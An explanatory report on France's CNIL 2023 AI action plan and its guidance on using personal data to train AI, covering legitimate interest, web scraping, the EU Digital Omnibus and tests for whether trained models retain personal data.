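# The CNIL's 2023 action plan on artificial intelligence and its guidance on training AI with personal data

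## The 2023 plan and the guidance that followed

The Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL) is France's data protection authority. It advises government and business on the law of personal data, takes complaints from the public, inspects organisations and can fine them. On 16 May 2023 it published an action plan for artificial intelligence, prompted largely by ChatGPT. Over the next two years it issued a series of how-to sheets explaining to developers how it applies the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on the use of personal data, to training AI systems on such data.

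The CNIL is not a large authority. According to slides about its work (CNIL, 2024), it had a budget of €26.3 million and 288 staff posts in 2023. That year it received 16,433 complaints, 35% more than the year before, and made 340 inspections, on all subjects, not only AI.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Companies train such chatbots on huge quantities of text, much of it from the web, including text about people who have no dealings with the company. Users type in more information about themselves and others, and the chatbot's answers may include statements about people. The CNIL received complaints about ChatGPT before it had worked out how the GDPR applied to such chatbots. On 13 April 2023, it opened a procedure on five of these complaints, including one from the member of parliament Eric Bothorel (Blocman, *ChatGPT scrutinised by data protection agencies*, 2023). Meanwhile,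 France's digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, was arguing against blocking ChatGPT.

Under the GDPR, personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A forum post counts if someone could work out who wrote it, even if anyone can read it online. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data and is responsible for that use. The CNIL explains in *AI system development* (2026) that this can be the company that starts an AI project and selects its own training data. A contractor who builds a system to a client's detailed instructions is a processor, with lighter duties, but if the client only sets a goal and leaves the design to the contractor, the contractor is the controller.

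Every use of personal data also needs one of the six legal bases in the GDPR. Consent is the best known, but private AI developers more often rely on legitimate interest, which permits the use of data without consent if the interest is lawful, the use is necessary and the effect on people is not disproportionate.

Purpose limitation means that an organisation may use personal data only for a specific goal defined in advance, and data minimisation means that it may use only the data relevant and necessary to that goal. Both rules are harder to apply to a large language model than to a payroll system, because developers cannot list beforehand everything people will do with the model and generally want as much varied text as they can get.

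### The plan of 16 May 2023

The CNIL had been working on algorithms since 2017, when it ran a public debate and published a report on their ethics. In April 2022 it published fact sheets on AI and a self-assessment guide for organisations online. The same year it took a position on "augmented" cameras, which use AI software to analyse images of public space. On 26 January 2023, the CNIL (2023) announced an AI service of five people, including lawyers and engineers. The service was to build expertise, help investigate complaints, prepare for the European AI regulation then under negotiation, and run experiments with LINC, the CNIL's digital innovation laboratory.

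Along with the new service, the CNIL began a programme of work on training databases. It deliberately excluded the models and left their sharing and reuse for separate work. This made the first task manageable but postponed the question of whether a trained model contains personal data, on which the CNIL did not consult until mid-2024.

The plan itself, the CNIL's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), has four strands. Under the first, understanding AI systems and their effects on people, the CNIL listed six matters for study:

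- whether the data processing behind these tools is fair and transparent;
- how to protect publicly available data against web scraping, the automated collection of data from websites;
- how to protect what users type in, from its collection to its possible reuse in training;
- what becomes of people's rights, over training data and also over the content that a system generates;
- how to guard against bias and discrimination;
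- what new security problems the tools bring.

Three weeks earlier, LINC had begun to address these topics in a four-part dossier on generative AI, dated 26 April 2023. One part, "ChatGPT: a well-trained smooth talker", explained how chatbots work and why data are so central to the underlying models. Another covered the legal questions raised by designing these models, in both intellectual property and data protection. A third dealt with ethics: unreliable information, malicious uses, and ways to detect machine-made content and warn the public about it. For the last part, LINC tested AI systems in three experiments.

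A June 2023 talk by Félicien Vallet, a CNIL staff member, shows that the CNIL's thinking was still unsettled. On his slides, Vallet (2023) asked whether a website could keep its text out of language models with a robots.txt file, which lists the pages that search engines' crawlers should leave alone. He thought the comparison with search engines was only partly apt, because a search engine builds an index of sites while a language model has many uses. He marked the question as still under consideration.

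The second strand was guidance. Many organisations had told the CNIL that they did not know how the GDPR applied to AI, especially to training generative systems. The CNIL promised a guide on sharing and reusing data, including data freely accessible on the internet. Starting in the summer of 2023, it would also publish a series of documents on designing systems and building training databases, covering six topics one by one. It planned to continue its ethical work on model sharing, bias and certification.

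The third strand was support for French and European innovators, mainly through "sandboxes", in which the CNIL gives selected projects tailored advice, and a programme of closer help for growing companies. The fourth was auditing and inspection, and the CNIL said it needed a tool for auditing AI systems. Its three priorities for 2023 were augmented cameras, the use of AI against fraud, and complaints, including those against OpenAI. It would check in particular whether developers had assessed the risks to people in a data protection impact assessment, informed those people, and prepared ways for them to exercise their rights.

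The CNIL proposed to advise AI companies and investigate them at the same time, while the rules were still being written. In the passage on OpenAI, it acknowledged that the legal framework for training and using generative AI needed clarifying, and said that it had begun a procedure.

### From six topics to the how-to sheets

The CNIL eventually published something on each of the six topics. The sheets are numbered 1 to 13, after an introductory sheet on scope. The dates below are those of first publication, which for the 2024 sheets was in French.

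| Topic promised in May 2023 | Sheet that answers it | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific research rules for building and reusing training databases | Sheet 2 (defining a purpose), with the rules on reuse in sheet 4 | 8 April 2024 |
| Purpose of general-purpose models | Sheet 2 | 8 April 2024 |
| Division of responsibility between those who build databases, train models and use them | Sheet 3 (legal status of AI providers) | 8 April 2024 |
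| Selection of training data, accuracy and minimisation | Sheets 6 and 7 (system design; data collection and management) | 8 April 2024 |
| | Sheet 11 (annotation) | 22 July 2025 |
| Individual rights | Sheet 10 | 7 February 2025 |
| Retention periods | Sheet 7 | 8 April 2024 |

The guidance matches the plan least closely on responsibility. In the plan, the CNIL promised to cover the organisations that use models as well as those that make them, but the sheets cover only development. In July 2025 it announced further guidance for designers, reusers and integrators, due in the second half of that year. *French data protection authority sets out 2026 GDPR and AI guidance agenda*, published by Digital Watch, describes a programme that still includes AI models.

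The first drafts went out for public consultation on 11 October 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *France*. By then the CNIL had met the main French companies, laboratories and public bodies in the field, and some had told it that four GDPR principles would hinder AI research or even prevent it. The CNIL, in a further release entitled *Artificial intelligence*, answered them point by point:

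- Purpose: a developer need not foresee every application at the training stage, provided it has defined the type of system and its main possible functions.
- Minimisation: very large datasets are acceptable, but the developer should select the data so as to avoid using personal data it does not need.
- Retention: a long period is possible for datasets that took heavy scientific and financial investment.
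- Reuse: a developer may reuse data found online unless someone collected them in a manifestly unlawful way, and the new purpose must be compatible with the original one.

The CNIL repeated these answers almost unchanged in February 2025. It later set a minimum level of detail for stating the purpose of processing: "the development and improvement of an AI system" is too broad, but "a large language model" is acceptable if accompanied by a description of its technical capabilities. This is a real concession to developers of general-purpose models, because they can describe a product's capabilities without specifying much about how anyone will use it.

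The CNIL adopted the first sheets on 18 January 2024 in its *Délibération n° 2024-011 du 18 janvier 2024 portant adoption d'une recommandation* (2024). It published them in French on 8 April and in English on 7 June. It had received 43 contributions, 29 of them from for-profit organisations, according to its *AI* (2024). It revised the drafts on scraping, impact assessments and the link with the AI Act. Contributors had also raised what the CNIL called structuring questions, which it left for later: how to inform people, how to handle their rights and when a developer may rely on legitimate interest.

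The CNIL held a second consultation from 10 June to 1 October 2024, with seven more draft sheets and a questionnaire about applying the GDPR to AI models. Its summary, *Synthèse des contributions* (2025), counts 62 replies, of which 43 came from companies, professional bodies and law or consulting firms and three from civil society associations. These counts do not measure influence, but the CNIL heard far more often from those who wanted to use data than from those speaking for the people the data describe.

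The final versions came out in three batches:

- On 7 February 2025, during the AI Action Summit in France, the CNIL published *AI and GDPR* (2025) with the sheets on informing people and on their rights.
- In June 2025 it issued the sheets on legitimate interest and on web scraping.
- On 22 July 2025, with the CNIL's *AI* (2025), it completed the development series with sheets on annotation, on security and on how to tell whether the GDPR applies to a trained model, and announced PANAME, a project to build software for that last test.

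It held back the draft sheet on releasing models as open source, which it planned to redo as a separate use case.

The CNIL finalised its detailed guidance on legitimate interest, the legal basis most private developers rely on, more than two years after its 2023 action plan. Anyone who trained a model in 2023 or 2024 had only the general sheet on legal bases and a draft of this guidance. The English summary of the recommendations is dated 5 January 2026, but the CNIL had finished all the sheets it covers by July 2025.

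### What force the sheets have, and what they cover

The sheets are not binding. The CNIL states in *What is the scope of the AI how-to sheets?* (2024) that controllers may depart from them on their own responsibility if they can justify their choices. However, the sheets mix advice with reminders of the law, which developers must still follow. A developer cannot depart from the need for a legal basis, because it comes from the GDPR itself, but it can decline to consult an ethics committee about its design choices, which the CNIL recommends as good practice. Where the CNIL recommends a way to meet a legal duty, a developer may choose another method. Since the CNIL both wrote the recommendations and carries out inspections, a prudent developer will keep a written record of its reasons for doing so.

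All the sheets concern development, meaning the design of a system, the creation of its dataset and the training of the model. They cover machine learning systems with a defined use and general-purpose ones, whether they are trained once or keep learning from usage data. They do not cover deployment, the phase in which an organisation puts the system to use. *Ensemble des fiches pratiques IA* (2024), the CNIL's chart of the whole series, lists separate sheets on deployment, with topics including purposes, legal status, rights and security, but the CNIL left these for later publication. The series excludes systems for law enforcement, state security and national defence.

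The CNIL notes in *Regulations on the protection of personal data* that a company established in the EU must follow the GDPR when it reuses a dataset compiled outside the EU about people who live there, or when it uses a model trained outside the EU that contains personal data. A company with no EU establishment must also follow the GDPR if it targets people in the EU or monitors their behaviour.

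The AI Act, the EU regulation on artificial intelligence adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems by risk and places most of its duties on their providers. The CNIL treats it as a complement to data protection law and holds that GDPR duties apply regardless of the Act's timetable. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, which they can also use as part of the information they give people under the GDPR. Developers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk will in principle need a data protection impact assessment if they use personal data. But compliance with one law does not prove compliance with the other, and the CNIL's checklist *Development of AI Systems* (2026) does not cover the AI Act's obligations.

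### Three positions on the GDPR and training

The CNIL keeps contributions to its consultations confidential, so the public record is incomplete, though some contributors published their own. Criteo (2024), a French online advertising company with an AI laboratory of more than 100 engineers and researchers, objected to having to analyse whether each model is anonymous. It argued that the GDPR is technology-neutral and that this duty would create a stricter regime for AI alone. It asked the CNIL to judge reasonable risks in context instead of applying a precautionary principle, and warned that legal uncertainty could keep models off the European market. Criteo has a stake in the issue because it trains its own models on data about internet users, and it told the CNIL that those models should not need the analysis.

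The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank attached to the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, was friendlier. In *How-to sheets on the development of artificial intelligence systems (second series)* (2024), it supported the CNIL on legitimate interest and praised the regulator's practical approach. It objected to strict readings of the old data protection principles, which it said regulators must reinterpret as technology changes. It argued, for instance, that minimisation could not mean using less data than a high-quality model needs. Outside the consultation, the trade association CCIA Europe (2025) listed the points where developers struggle to apply the GDPR to AI, which cover most of the core of the regulation: what counts as personal data, legal basis, sensitive data, minimisation, purpose and accuracy.

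Privacy advocates think the CNIL is too permissive. In its summary of the second consultation, the CNIL reports that civil society representatives, whom it does not name, criticised the default use of legitimate interest and wanted consent instead. They argued that data from people who had agreed would be enough to train models. Some of them, along with some researchers, also thought "developing an AI system" was too vague to count as a legitimate interest. The privacy organisation noyb made a similar case in a complaint to the CNIL against Meta. According to noyb, it filed the complaint on 6 June 2024, four days before the CNIL put its draft on legitimate interest out for comment. It argued that Meta planned to feed the data of more than 400 million people in Europe irreversibly into undefined "artificial intelligence" technology, and that Meta had no legitimate interest that outweighed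 the interests of those people.

The CNIL rejects both conclusions. It calls the idea that the GDPR prevents AI innovation in Europe a misconception, and it refuses to rank consent above the other legal bases. It argues that the GDPR's principles can be adapted to AI without being abandoned, and that people will trust AI only if developers respect those principles. The first claim is an interpretation of the law, which courts and other authorities can test, and the second is a prediction. Neither addresses what compliance will cost developers, which is much of what troubles Criteo, and neither will satisfy someone who believes, as noyb does, that Meta should have asked users for consent first.

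## Whether personal data may be used to train AI

The CNIL allows developers to train AI on personal data if they can justify the use at each step. The developer defines a purpose, chooses a legal basis, limits what it collects and checks any dataset it takes from others. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, took much the same approach in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), to which the CNIL contributed. The EDPB took comments until 30 October 2026, so the text may still change.

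### Purpose and legal basis

Purpose comes first because the later tests, such as whether the data are necessary, depend on it. If the developer already knows how people will use the system, that use is also the purpose of the training. For a general-purpose model, the developer can state the purpose by describing the type of system and its technical capabilities. The CNIL also suggests naming the riskiest foreseeable capabilities, any functions the developer has excluded by design, and how it will release the model. Researchers may start with a looser purpose and refine it as they go.

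Consent suits a developer that collects data directly from people who can refuse without losing anything, such as access to a service. A company that scrapes the web has no direct contact with the people whose data it collects. It often does not know who wrote a post, and finding out could mean collecting more personal data. The EDPB thinks consent is most probably not available for scraping. It adds that neither a public post nor the absence of a robots.txt file on a website counts as consent to scraping. Public bodies may be able to rely on a public-interest task laid down in law. Most private developers are left with legitimate interest, and must pass its tests of legitimacy, necessity and balance.

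Legitimacy is the easiest condition to establish. The interest must be lawful, clearly defined and linked to the developer's activities, and it may be commercial. The CNIL's examples include offering a conversational assistant and detecting fraud. The interest is the benefit the developer expects, while the purpose is what it uses the data to do. Several companies asked to define the interest by the model's type and functions, as with the purpose. The CNIL instead asks developers to state at least whether the objective is commercial, public or scientific, and whether it is internal or external to the organisation. The EDPB's draft has almost the same wording. Meeting this requirement takes little detail, since "commercial and external" describes nearly every chatbot on the market.

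To show that personal data are necessary, the developer must explain why anonymised data, or data that do not concern people, would not be enough. The CNIL also expects the developer to choose the technique that needs the least personal data for a comparable result, so it should not use deep learning routinely.

Most of the dispute is about how to balance the developer's interest against the sensitivity of the data and the risks to people. The CNIL gives less weight to an interest that benefits only one private company than to one that society shares. The developer must also consider risks that appear only once the model is in use, such as discrimination caused by an unrepresentative dataset. Some contributors wanted to leave out risks from use altogether, but the CNIL refused. Safeguards can tip the balance in the developer's favour, but the EDPB counts only those that go beyond what the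 GDPR already requires.

The balance also depends on what people can reasonably expect. The CNIL looks at whether anyone can read the page, what kind of site and content it is, and whether the site restricts scraping. In the EDPB's examples, users can expect AI developers to scrape their content if an open platform has no ban on scraping and warns them that others may scrape it, but not if the platform blocks crawlers and states that it does not allow AI training. Many ordinary forums fall between these examples, with neither a ban nor a warning.

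### Scraping, reuse and the size of datasets

The CNIL's *The legal basis of legitimate interest* (2026), its sheet on scraping, starts from the position that the GDPR does not prohibit scraping as such. The sheets are not binding, but the CNIL derives certain measures from legal duties and treats them as mandatory. The developer must:

- decide before collection which categories of data it needs;
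- keep out data it does not need, sensitive data above all, by filtering or by avoiding whole types of website;
- delete at once any irrelevant data that it collects by accident;
- stay off sites that oppose scraping by technical means, such as robots.txt or a CAPTCHA, a test designed to let people in and keep programs out.

Depending on the risk, a project may need one or more other safeguards. The developer can keep a default exclusion list of sites with particularly sensitive content, such as health forums, and collect only what people can read without an account. It can publicise its plans widely, let people object in advance without giving reasons, and leave a reasonable delay before training. It can also anonymise or pseudonymise the data immediately after collection, for instance by replacing usernames, and prevent anyone from using identifiers to trace the authors.

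The CNIL is less clear about whether developers may scrape a site that forbids it only in its terms of use. It lists avoiding such sites among the additional safeguards, but also says that people do not reasonably expect scraping from a site whose terms restrict it. A cautious developer will not scrape these sites.

Many developers download a dataset that someone else has compiled. Before reusing a public one, the CNIL recommends that they check and document four points:

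- the dataset's description mentions the source of the data;
- the dataset does not manifestly come from a crime or offence, and no court or authority has publicly condemned it and ordered its removal or banned its use;
- there is no glaring doubt about its lawfulness, and its documentation sufficiently explains how the data were collected;
- it contains no sensitive data or data about offences, or, if it does, the developer has made further checks that it may use them.

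The CNIL considers these checks generally sufficient if the developer follows its other recommendations. The developer need not verify that the compiler met every GDPR duty, but it must investigate if someone reports a problem, and it still needs its own legal basis. These obligations are lighter than those it would have if it scraped the same pages itself.

Minimisation limits data to what the purpose requires, which can still be a very large dataset. A model meant to handle everyday language needs text by many writers, but not their bank details or telephone numbers. The CNIL recommends a small pilot study, possibly with synthetic data, and regular reviews of the dataset. The EDPB suggests filters that recognise items such as social security numbers by their format. However, a developer can rarely prove that it needed a particular forum post, only that such posts are useful in bulk.

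### An illustrative case: three forums and a chatbot

Suppose a French company wants to train a chatbot to answer everyday questions in colloquial French. It plans to scrape three forums that anyone can read without an account: a home repair forum, a chronic illness forum, and a car forum whose robots.txt file disallows crawling.

The company defines its purpose as developing a large language model that can answer questions, summarise and draft text in French, which is specific enough for the CNIL. Because the company cannot ask thousands of pseudonymous posters for consent, it relies on its legitimate interest in offering a conversational assistant, which the CNIL gives as an example of such an interest. To test whether it needs the personal data, it runs a pilot with synthetic text, finds that the model handles informal questions poorly, and records the result. It concludes that it needs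 the discussions, but not the users' profile pages or contact details.

The company cannot use the car forum, because it must respect a technical block. It also drops the illness forum, even though that forum is open to crawlers and the CNIL mentions health forums only under its additional safeguards. The company must leave out sensitive data that it does not need, and it does not need people's medical histories for this chatbot. It would also have to find an exception to the GDPR's ban on processing health data.

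The company filters telephone numbers out of the home repairs forum data, replaces usernames and deletes any health information it detects. It announces its plans and gives people a month to object before training starts. It can then very probably use the forum under the CNIL's reasoning. The EDPB gives an example of a text generator that passes the balancing test with similar safeguards. The developer in that example also excludes works whose copyright holders have objected to text and data mining, so the company should check for such objections.

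Excluding a list of health forums still leaves some risk of collecting health data, because people also disclose it elsewhere. For example, a man who asks how to fit a grab rail may mention that his wife has multiple sclerosis.

If the company instead downloaded an archive of all three forums, it would examine the health data as a result of the four checks and probably remove them. If the archive's description showed that its compiler had ignored the car forum's robots.txt file, the company would have reason to doubt that that part of the archive was lawful.

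### Where scraping became unlawful

The CNIL has fined companies for scraping, though neither of its two best-known cases involved training a chatbot. In October 2022 it fined Clearview AI, a US company, €20 million. Clearview had collected more than 20 billion images from the web and built a facial recognition search engine that it sold to police forces. The CNIL found that Clearview had no legal basis for this. People who put a photograph online do not expect a company to use it to identify them for the police, and Clearview's commercial interest could not justify the intrusion.

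In December 2024 the CNIL fined the French company Kaspr €240,000. Kaspr sold a browser extension that gave customers the contact details of people whose LinkedIn profiles they visited, drawing on a database of about 160 million contacts. The CNIL objected in particular that Kaspr had collected contact details from people who had chosen to limit who could see those details on LinkedIn.

Neither case determines whether personal data may be used to train a model. Clearview and Kaspr scraped data so that customers could identify or contact particular people, whereas a chatbot developer generally wants patterns of language, not information about any one author. Clearview also used biometric data, which the GDPR protects more strictly. But the CNIL's reasoning about people's expectations also applies to training. The fact that the data was public did not justify Clearview's scraping, and Kaspr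 could not override a restriction that people had set themselves. The EDPB gives an example closer to generative AI, in which a company collects voice recordings online to build a voice generator and does nothing to protect the data or prevent misuse. That company cannot rely on legitimate interest.

### Objections from privacy advocates and developers

Privacy advocates argue that people do not expect their data to be used to train AI and have no workable way to refuse. Many contributors to the CNIL's consultation said that nobody could have foreseen such use before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. A website's operator controls its robots.txt file, so people who post on the site or are written about there cannot use it to refuse scraping. *S'opposer à la collecte de données par des robots moissonneurs* (2026), a study by the CNIL's own laboratory, describes the ways to opt out of scraping as fallible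 and unsuited to personal data. The EDPB acknowledges that even people who know about scraping can do little to keep their data from being collected, and that developers cannot easily delete the data from a model after training.

The advocates' case is stronger for sensitive data. According to Hogan Lovells' *Development of an AI system*, the CNIL requires developers to delete such data as soon as they become aware of them, except data that people have manifestly made public through a clear and deliberate act. This exception might cover what a patient writes openly about their own illness, but not what a relative writes about it.

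The EDPB accepts that some sensitive data will probably get past every filter. In a 2019 judgment, the EU's Court of Justice applied the ban on sensitive data to search engines only within their responsibilities, powers and capabilities, and the EDPB proposes to apply the same approach to AI developers. In Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), lawyers at Squire Patton Boggs object that a search engine can remove a result for one person on request, whereas a developer can only filter a trained model's output. This is a serious weakness in the analogy. The privacy organisation EPIC has also asked the EDPB to go further.

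The CNIL replies that no general rule for or against legitimate interest is possible. Developers who rely on it need strong safeguards, and those who cannot meet its conditions need consent. This answers the claim that consent must always come first, but it helps people who want to refuse much less, because the right to object in advance is only an additional safeguard. The CNIL itself lists the difficulty of avoiding scraping among the risks to free expression. It has called for a specific law on scraping, notably in an opinion of December 2022, and presents its sheet as interim guidance in the absence of one. Without such a law, it has treated some scraping by public authorities looking for offences as prohibited.

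Developers object that the safeguards are costly, have uncertain legal effect, and do not bind competitors elsewhere. Lawyers at Squire Patton Boggs partly agree. They note that the EDPB expects developers to exclude categories of data before collection, but acknowledges that an untargeted crawler may gather personal data that its operator cannot list. They also doubt that data protection authorities can judge whether a scraper has infringed copyright or database rights.

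In August 2026, Zyte argued in *Why Europe’s new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark* that giving legal force to robots.txt, a rudimentary standard some 30 years old, would disenfranchise users and create accidental monopolies. Zyte has a commercial interest because it sells scraping services, but it is right, and privacy advocates agree, that a file written for robots is a poor guide to what a person wants.

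The CNIL replies to developers that the GDPR allows commercial interests, research and large datasets, and that its four checks let them use other people's data without fully auditing it. Some uncertainty remains because the CNIL weighs developers' interests against individuals' rights case by case. The GDPR also covers foreign competitors that target or monitor people in the EU, but enforcing it against them can be difficult. In 2023 the CNIL imposed a further €5.2 million penalty on Clearview for failing to comply with the CNIL's earlier order.

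In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a German consumer organisation's request for an urgent injunction to stop Meta from training AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. It found, on a summary examination, that Meta could rely on legitimate interest, and took into account that users could object or make their posts private. The ruling does not bind the CNIL, which often considers consent the most appropriate basis when a company can ask its users directly, as Meta could have.

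### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the GDPR, the AI Act and other laws. The package would save businesses €5 billion by 2029, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026). A new Article 88c of the GDPR would expressly confirm that organisations may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. The Commission also proposed a new exception to the ban on processing sensitive data.

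In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, supported Article 88c on condition that lawmakers added safeguards (Agence Europe, 2026). The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, at first rejected the article in a draft of 15 April, as Agence Europe reported in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. A draft of 21 May brought legitimate interest back, as Tar and Newman (2026) reported in *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says*. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October and announced it in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

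The article is now Article 88bis. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, summarises it as allowing AI developers and operators to process personal data without consent, on the basis of legitimate interest under Article 6 of the GDPR. Cornelißen notes that many developers already do this, but that its legality has been disputed. The Council of the EU kept the existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. In an earlier paper, the Council's presidency proposed limiting the exception for sensitive data to incidental and residual processing, as the EDPB does in its draft.

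noyb calls the Council's text "digital expropriation". It reads Article 88bis as a presumption that a company's interest prevails whenever it uses data in the context of AI, even data that people entered decades ago or data about people who have never been its customers. The Council added references to the right to object and to organisations' duty to comply with the GDPR, but noyb points out that both apply anyway. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Article 6 remains the legal basis.

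The dispute is therefore about whether the balancing test in Article 6 still applies in full. If it does, the new article changes little for a developer that already follows the CNIL's procedure. If courts read the article as noyb does, people's expectations and the additional safeguards will matter much less.

The part of the package that postpones deadlines in the AI Act has been in force since July 2026, according to Cornelißen. The changes to the GDPR, including Article 88bis, are still not law in early December. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Parliament's political camps were still far apart in October.

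## Whether a trained model contains personal data

A legal basis such as legitimate interest covers the use of personal data in training. Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model's parameters. If nobody could realistically extract personal data from them, the model is anonymous and the GDPR does not apply to it.

Whether a model contains personal data matters a great deal to companies that use models they did not train. A bank running an anonymous model has GDPR duties only over the personal data in what people type and in the model's answers. If the model is not anonymous, the bank also needs a legal basis for using it, must keep it secure and must let people exercise their rights over it. The bank should also check whether the developer trained the model lawfully. According to *Do LLMs actually store data?*, an article by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, this takes considerable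 effort.

Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), training a model unlawfully should not make its later use unlawful if the developer then makes the model anonymous and running it involves no personal data. This gives developers a strong incentive to claim that their models are anonymous.

### The Hamburg authority: language models store no personal data

On 15 July 2024 the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, the German state's data protection authority, took the position in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that large language models never store personal data. Before a model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are usually shorter than words, and gives each one a number. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training adjusts the model's parameters to reflect which tokens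 tend to follow which, and in what context. The authority argues that the model therefore does not contain the name, only a tendency for "ller" to follow "Mü", which is a fact about German and not about anyone called Mia Müller. It contrasts tokens with IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers, which the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data because they point to a particular person.

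Researchers have nevertheless extracted training data from language models. The authority replies that an output may match the training data by coincidence, and that a successful attack may take disproportionate effort or break German law, in which case the Court does not count it as a means of identification. Nasr and colleagues reported in 2023 that one attack cost only $200, but the authority objects that this covered 25 million queries, not the expertise, the time or the comparison of the results with nine terabytes of data.

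On this view, nobody can demand that a developer correct or erase data in the model itself, and a company may use a model that someone else trained unlawfully. The GDPR still covers the training and the chatbot's output. Denmark's data protection authority had reached a similar view in October 2023, when it compared a model to a statistical report.

A text file containing someone's address is personal data, even though its characters mean nothing individually. The argument about tokens would wrongly exclude such a file. The Hamburg authority points out that a model, unlike an encrypted file, has no key that restores all the original data. But the GDPR protects each person, so a model contains personal data if someone can recover one person's address from it.

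The argument about effort is better, but it depends on how hard the attacks are, which can change. An attacker also needs less than the argument assumes. Researchers compare outputs with the training data to prove where a text came from, but someone who obtains a telephone number can call it without that proof.

Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) called the Hamburg finding controversial. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI (2025), opened a consultation on AI models by stating that they can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. They can do this because of memorisation, which means that a model retains particular items from its training data. A model that memorises retains a particular person's face as well as learning what faces look like in general. According to *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge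 the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025), researchers have described verbatim memorisation of facts as a feature of language models and not a bug, and some of those facts are personal data.

Bellet (2025) concluded in *Auditing Privacy in Machine Learning* that models trained on personal data cannot in general be considered anonymous. Bellet, a researcher at the French institute Inria, was speaking at a symposium at Criteo, which had objected to such analyses.

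### The EDPB: case by case

In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The EDPB answered in December that it does not always do so. Information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, and it can relate to a person even if its encoding hides the connection. This contradicts Hamburg's argument about tokens. The EDPB also did not conclude that every such model contains personal data, and it left authorities to decide case by case.

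Under the EDPB's test, a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model is "insignificant". The likelihood of queries producing such data, whether or not the user intends it, must also be insignificant. Both conditions must hold for every person whose data the developer used.

The assessment covers all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify someone. It includes the cost and time of an attack, the available technology, and other information that could help with identification. A model that anyone can download may need tougher tests than one that only a few employees can access, but the developer must also consider people who gain access without permission.

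The Hamburg authority and the EDPB cite the same paragraph of a 2016 judgment of the Court of Justice. The Hamburg authority uses it to exclude attacks that are laborious or illegal, and the EDPB uses it to support its "insignificant" threshold. The Court had not ruled on language models when the Hamburg authority published its paper.

### The CNIL's status analysis

The CNIL turned the EDPB's test into a procedure called a status analysis, which it explains in one of its July 2025 sheets, published in English as *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). The company that develops the model normally carries out the analysis. If the company concludes that the GDPR does not apply, it must be able to show the analysis to the CNIL.

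If the training data include no personal data, the CNIL presumes that the model is anonymous. If they do, the developer then asks whether it designed the model to provide information about people in the training set. A model designed for that purpose, such as the EDPB's example of a voice generator fine-tuned to mimic one person, cannot be anonymous and needs no testing.

For all other models, the developer looks for signs of memorisation. The main ones are:

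- identifying or precise data, such as names, faces, addresses or exact dates of birth;
- rare data, which a model tends to memorise because they do not fit the general pattern;
- duplicated data, which the model processes repeatedly during training;
- many parameters relative to the amount of training data, which let the model capture individual records as well as general patterns;
- overfitting, which means that the model matches its training data too closely;
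- no differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one record can affect the model, for instance by adding noise during training.

The developer also considers whether it used personal data for fine-tuning, whether the model generates content resembling its training data, and whether researchers or journalists have reported successful attacks on similar models.

A single sign that a model may have memorised personal data can be enough to require testing. In one of the CNIL's examples, a model predicts the risk of lung cancer from air pollution, and its training data include few patients from certain areas. An attacker might use the model's scores to work out whether one of those patients has cancer, so the developer must test the model. A model that shows none of the signs may still have memorised personal data. The CNIL expects attack tests in most cases, and certainly for a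 large language model trained on unaltered web datasets.

### Attack tests and the choice to stop

The CNIL recommends starting with the easiest attacks and moving on to harder ones. Each family of test measures something different:

| Test | What the tester does | What success reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Regurgitation | Prompts a generative model and looks for training data in its output | Passages, images or other items that the model can reproduce |
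| Membership inference | Checks whether the model is unusually confident about a record | That the record was probably in the training set |
| Attribute inference | Takes an incomplete record and tries different values for the missing item | A fact about the person, such as income |
| Inversion or reconstruction | Adjusts random noise step by step until the model recognises a particular person | An approximation of the original data, such as a blurred face |

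For membership inference, a tester can also train substitute models on data it controls, compare how they respond to records they were and were not trained on, and look for the same difference in the target model. The Hamburg authority argues that this kind of attack shows only that a developer probably used a record, not that the model stores it. That is true, but membership can itself be sensitive, for example when the training set is a register of psychiatric patients, as the CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026) notes.

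The CNIL illustrates the procedure with a hospital that wants a language model to help write up medical consultations. The hospital trains the model on public text and then fine-tunes it on pseudonymised medical reports. Simple queries produce personal data from the public text but none from the reports. The model is therefore not anonymous, regardless of the results of later tests.

The hospital can stop there, but it must then assume that simple attacks could also extract the medical data, and protect the model accordingly. Or it can do the extra work of testing more complex attacks to measure the risk to the medical data separately. If that risk proves low, the hospital may need fewer safeguards, since personal data that anyone can already read online need less protection than confidential medical reports.

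### Why a low average score does not show anonymity

Neither the EDPB nor the CNIL sets a numerical threshold for "insignificant", so the developer has to interpret its test results. An overall score can be badly misleading, as an illustrative calculation shows.

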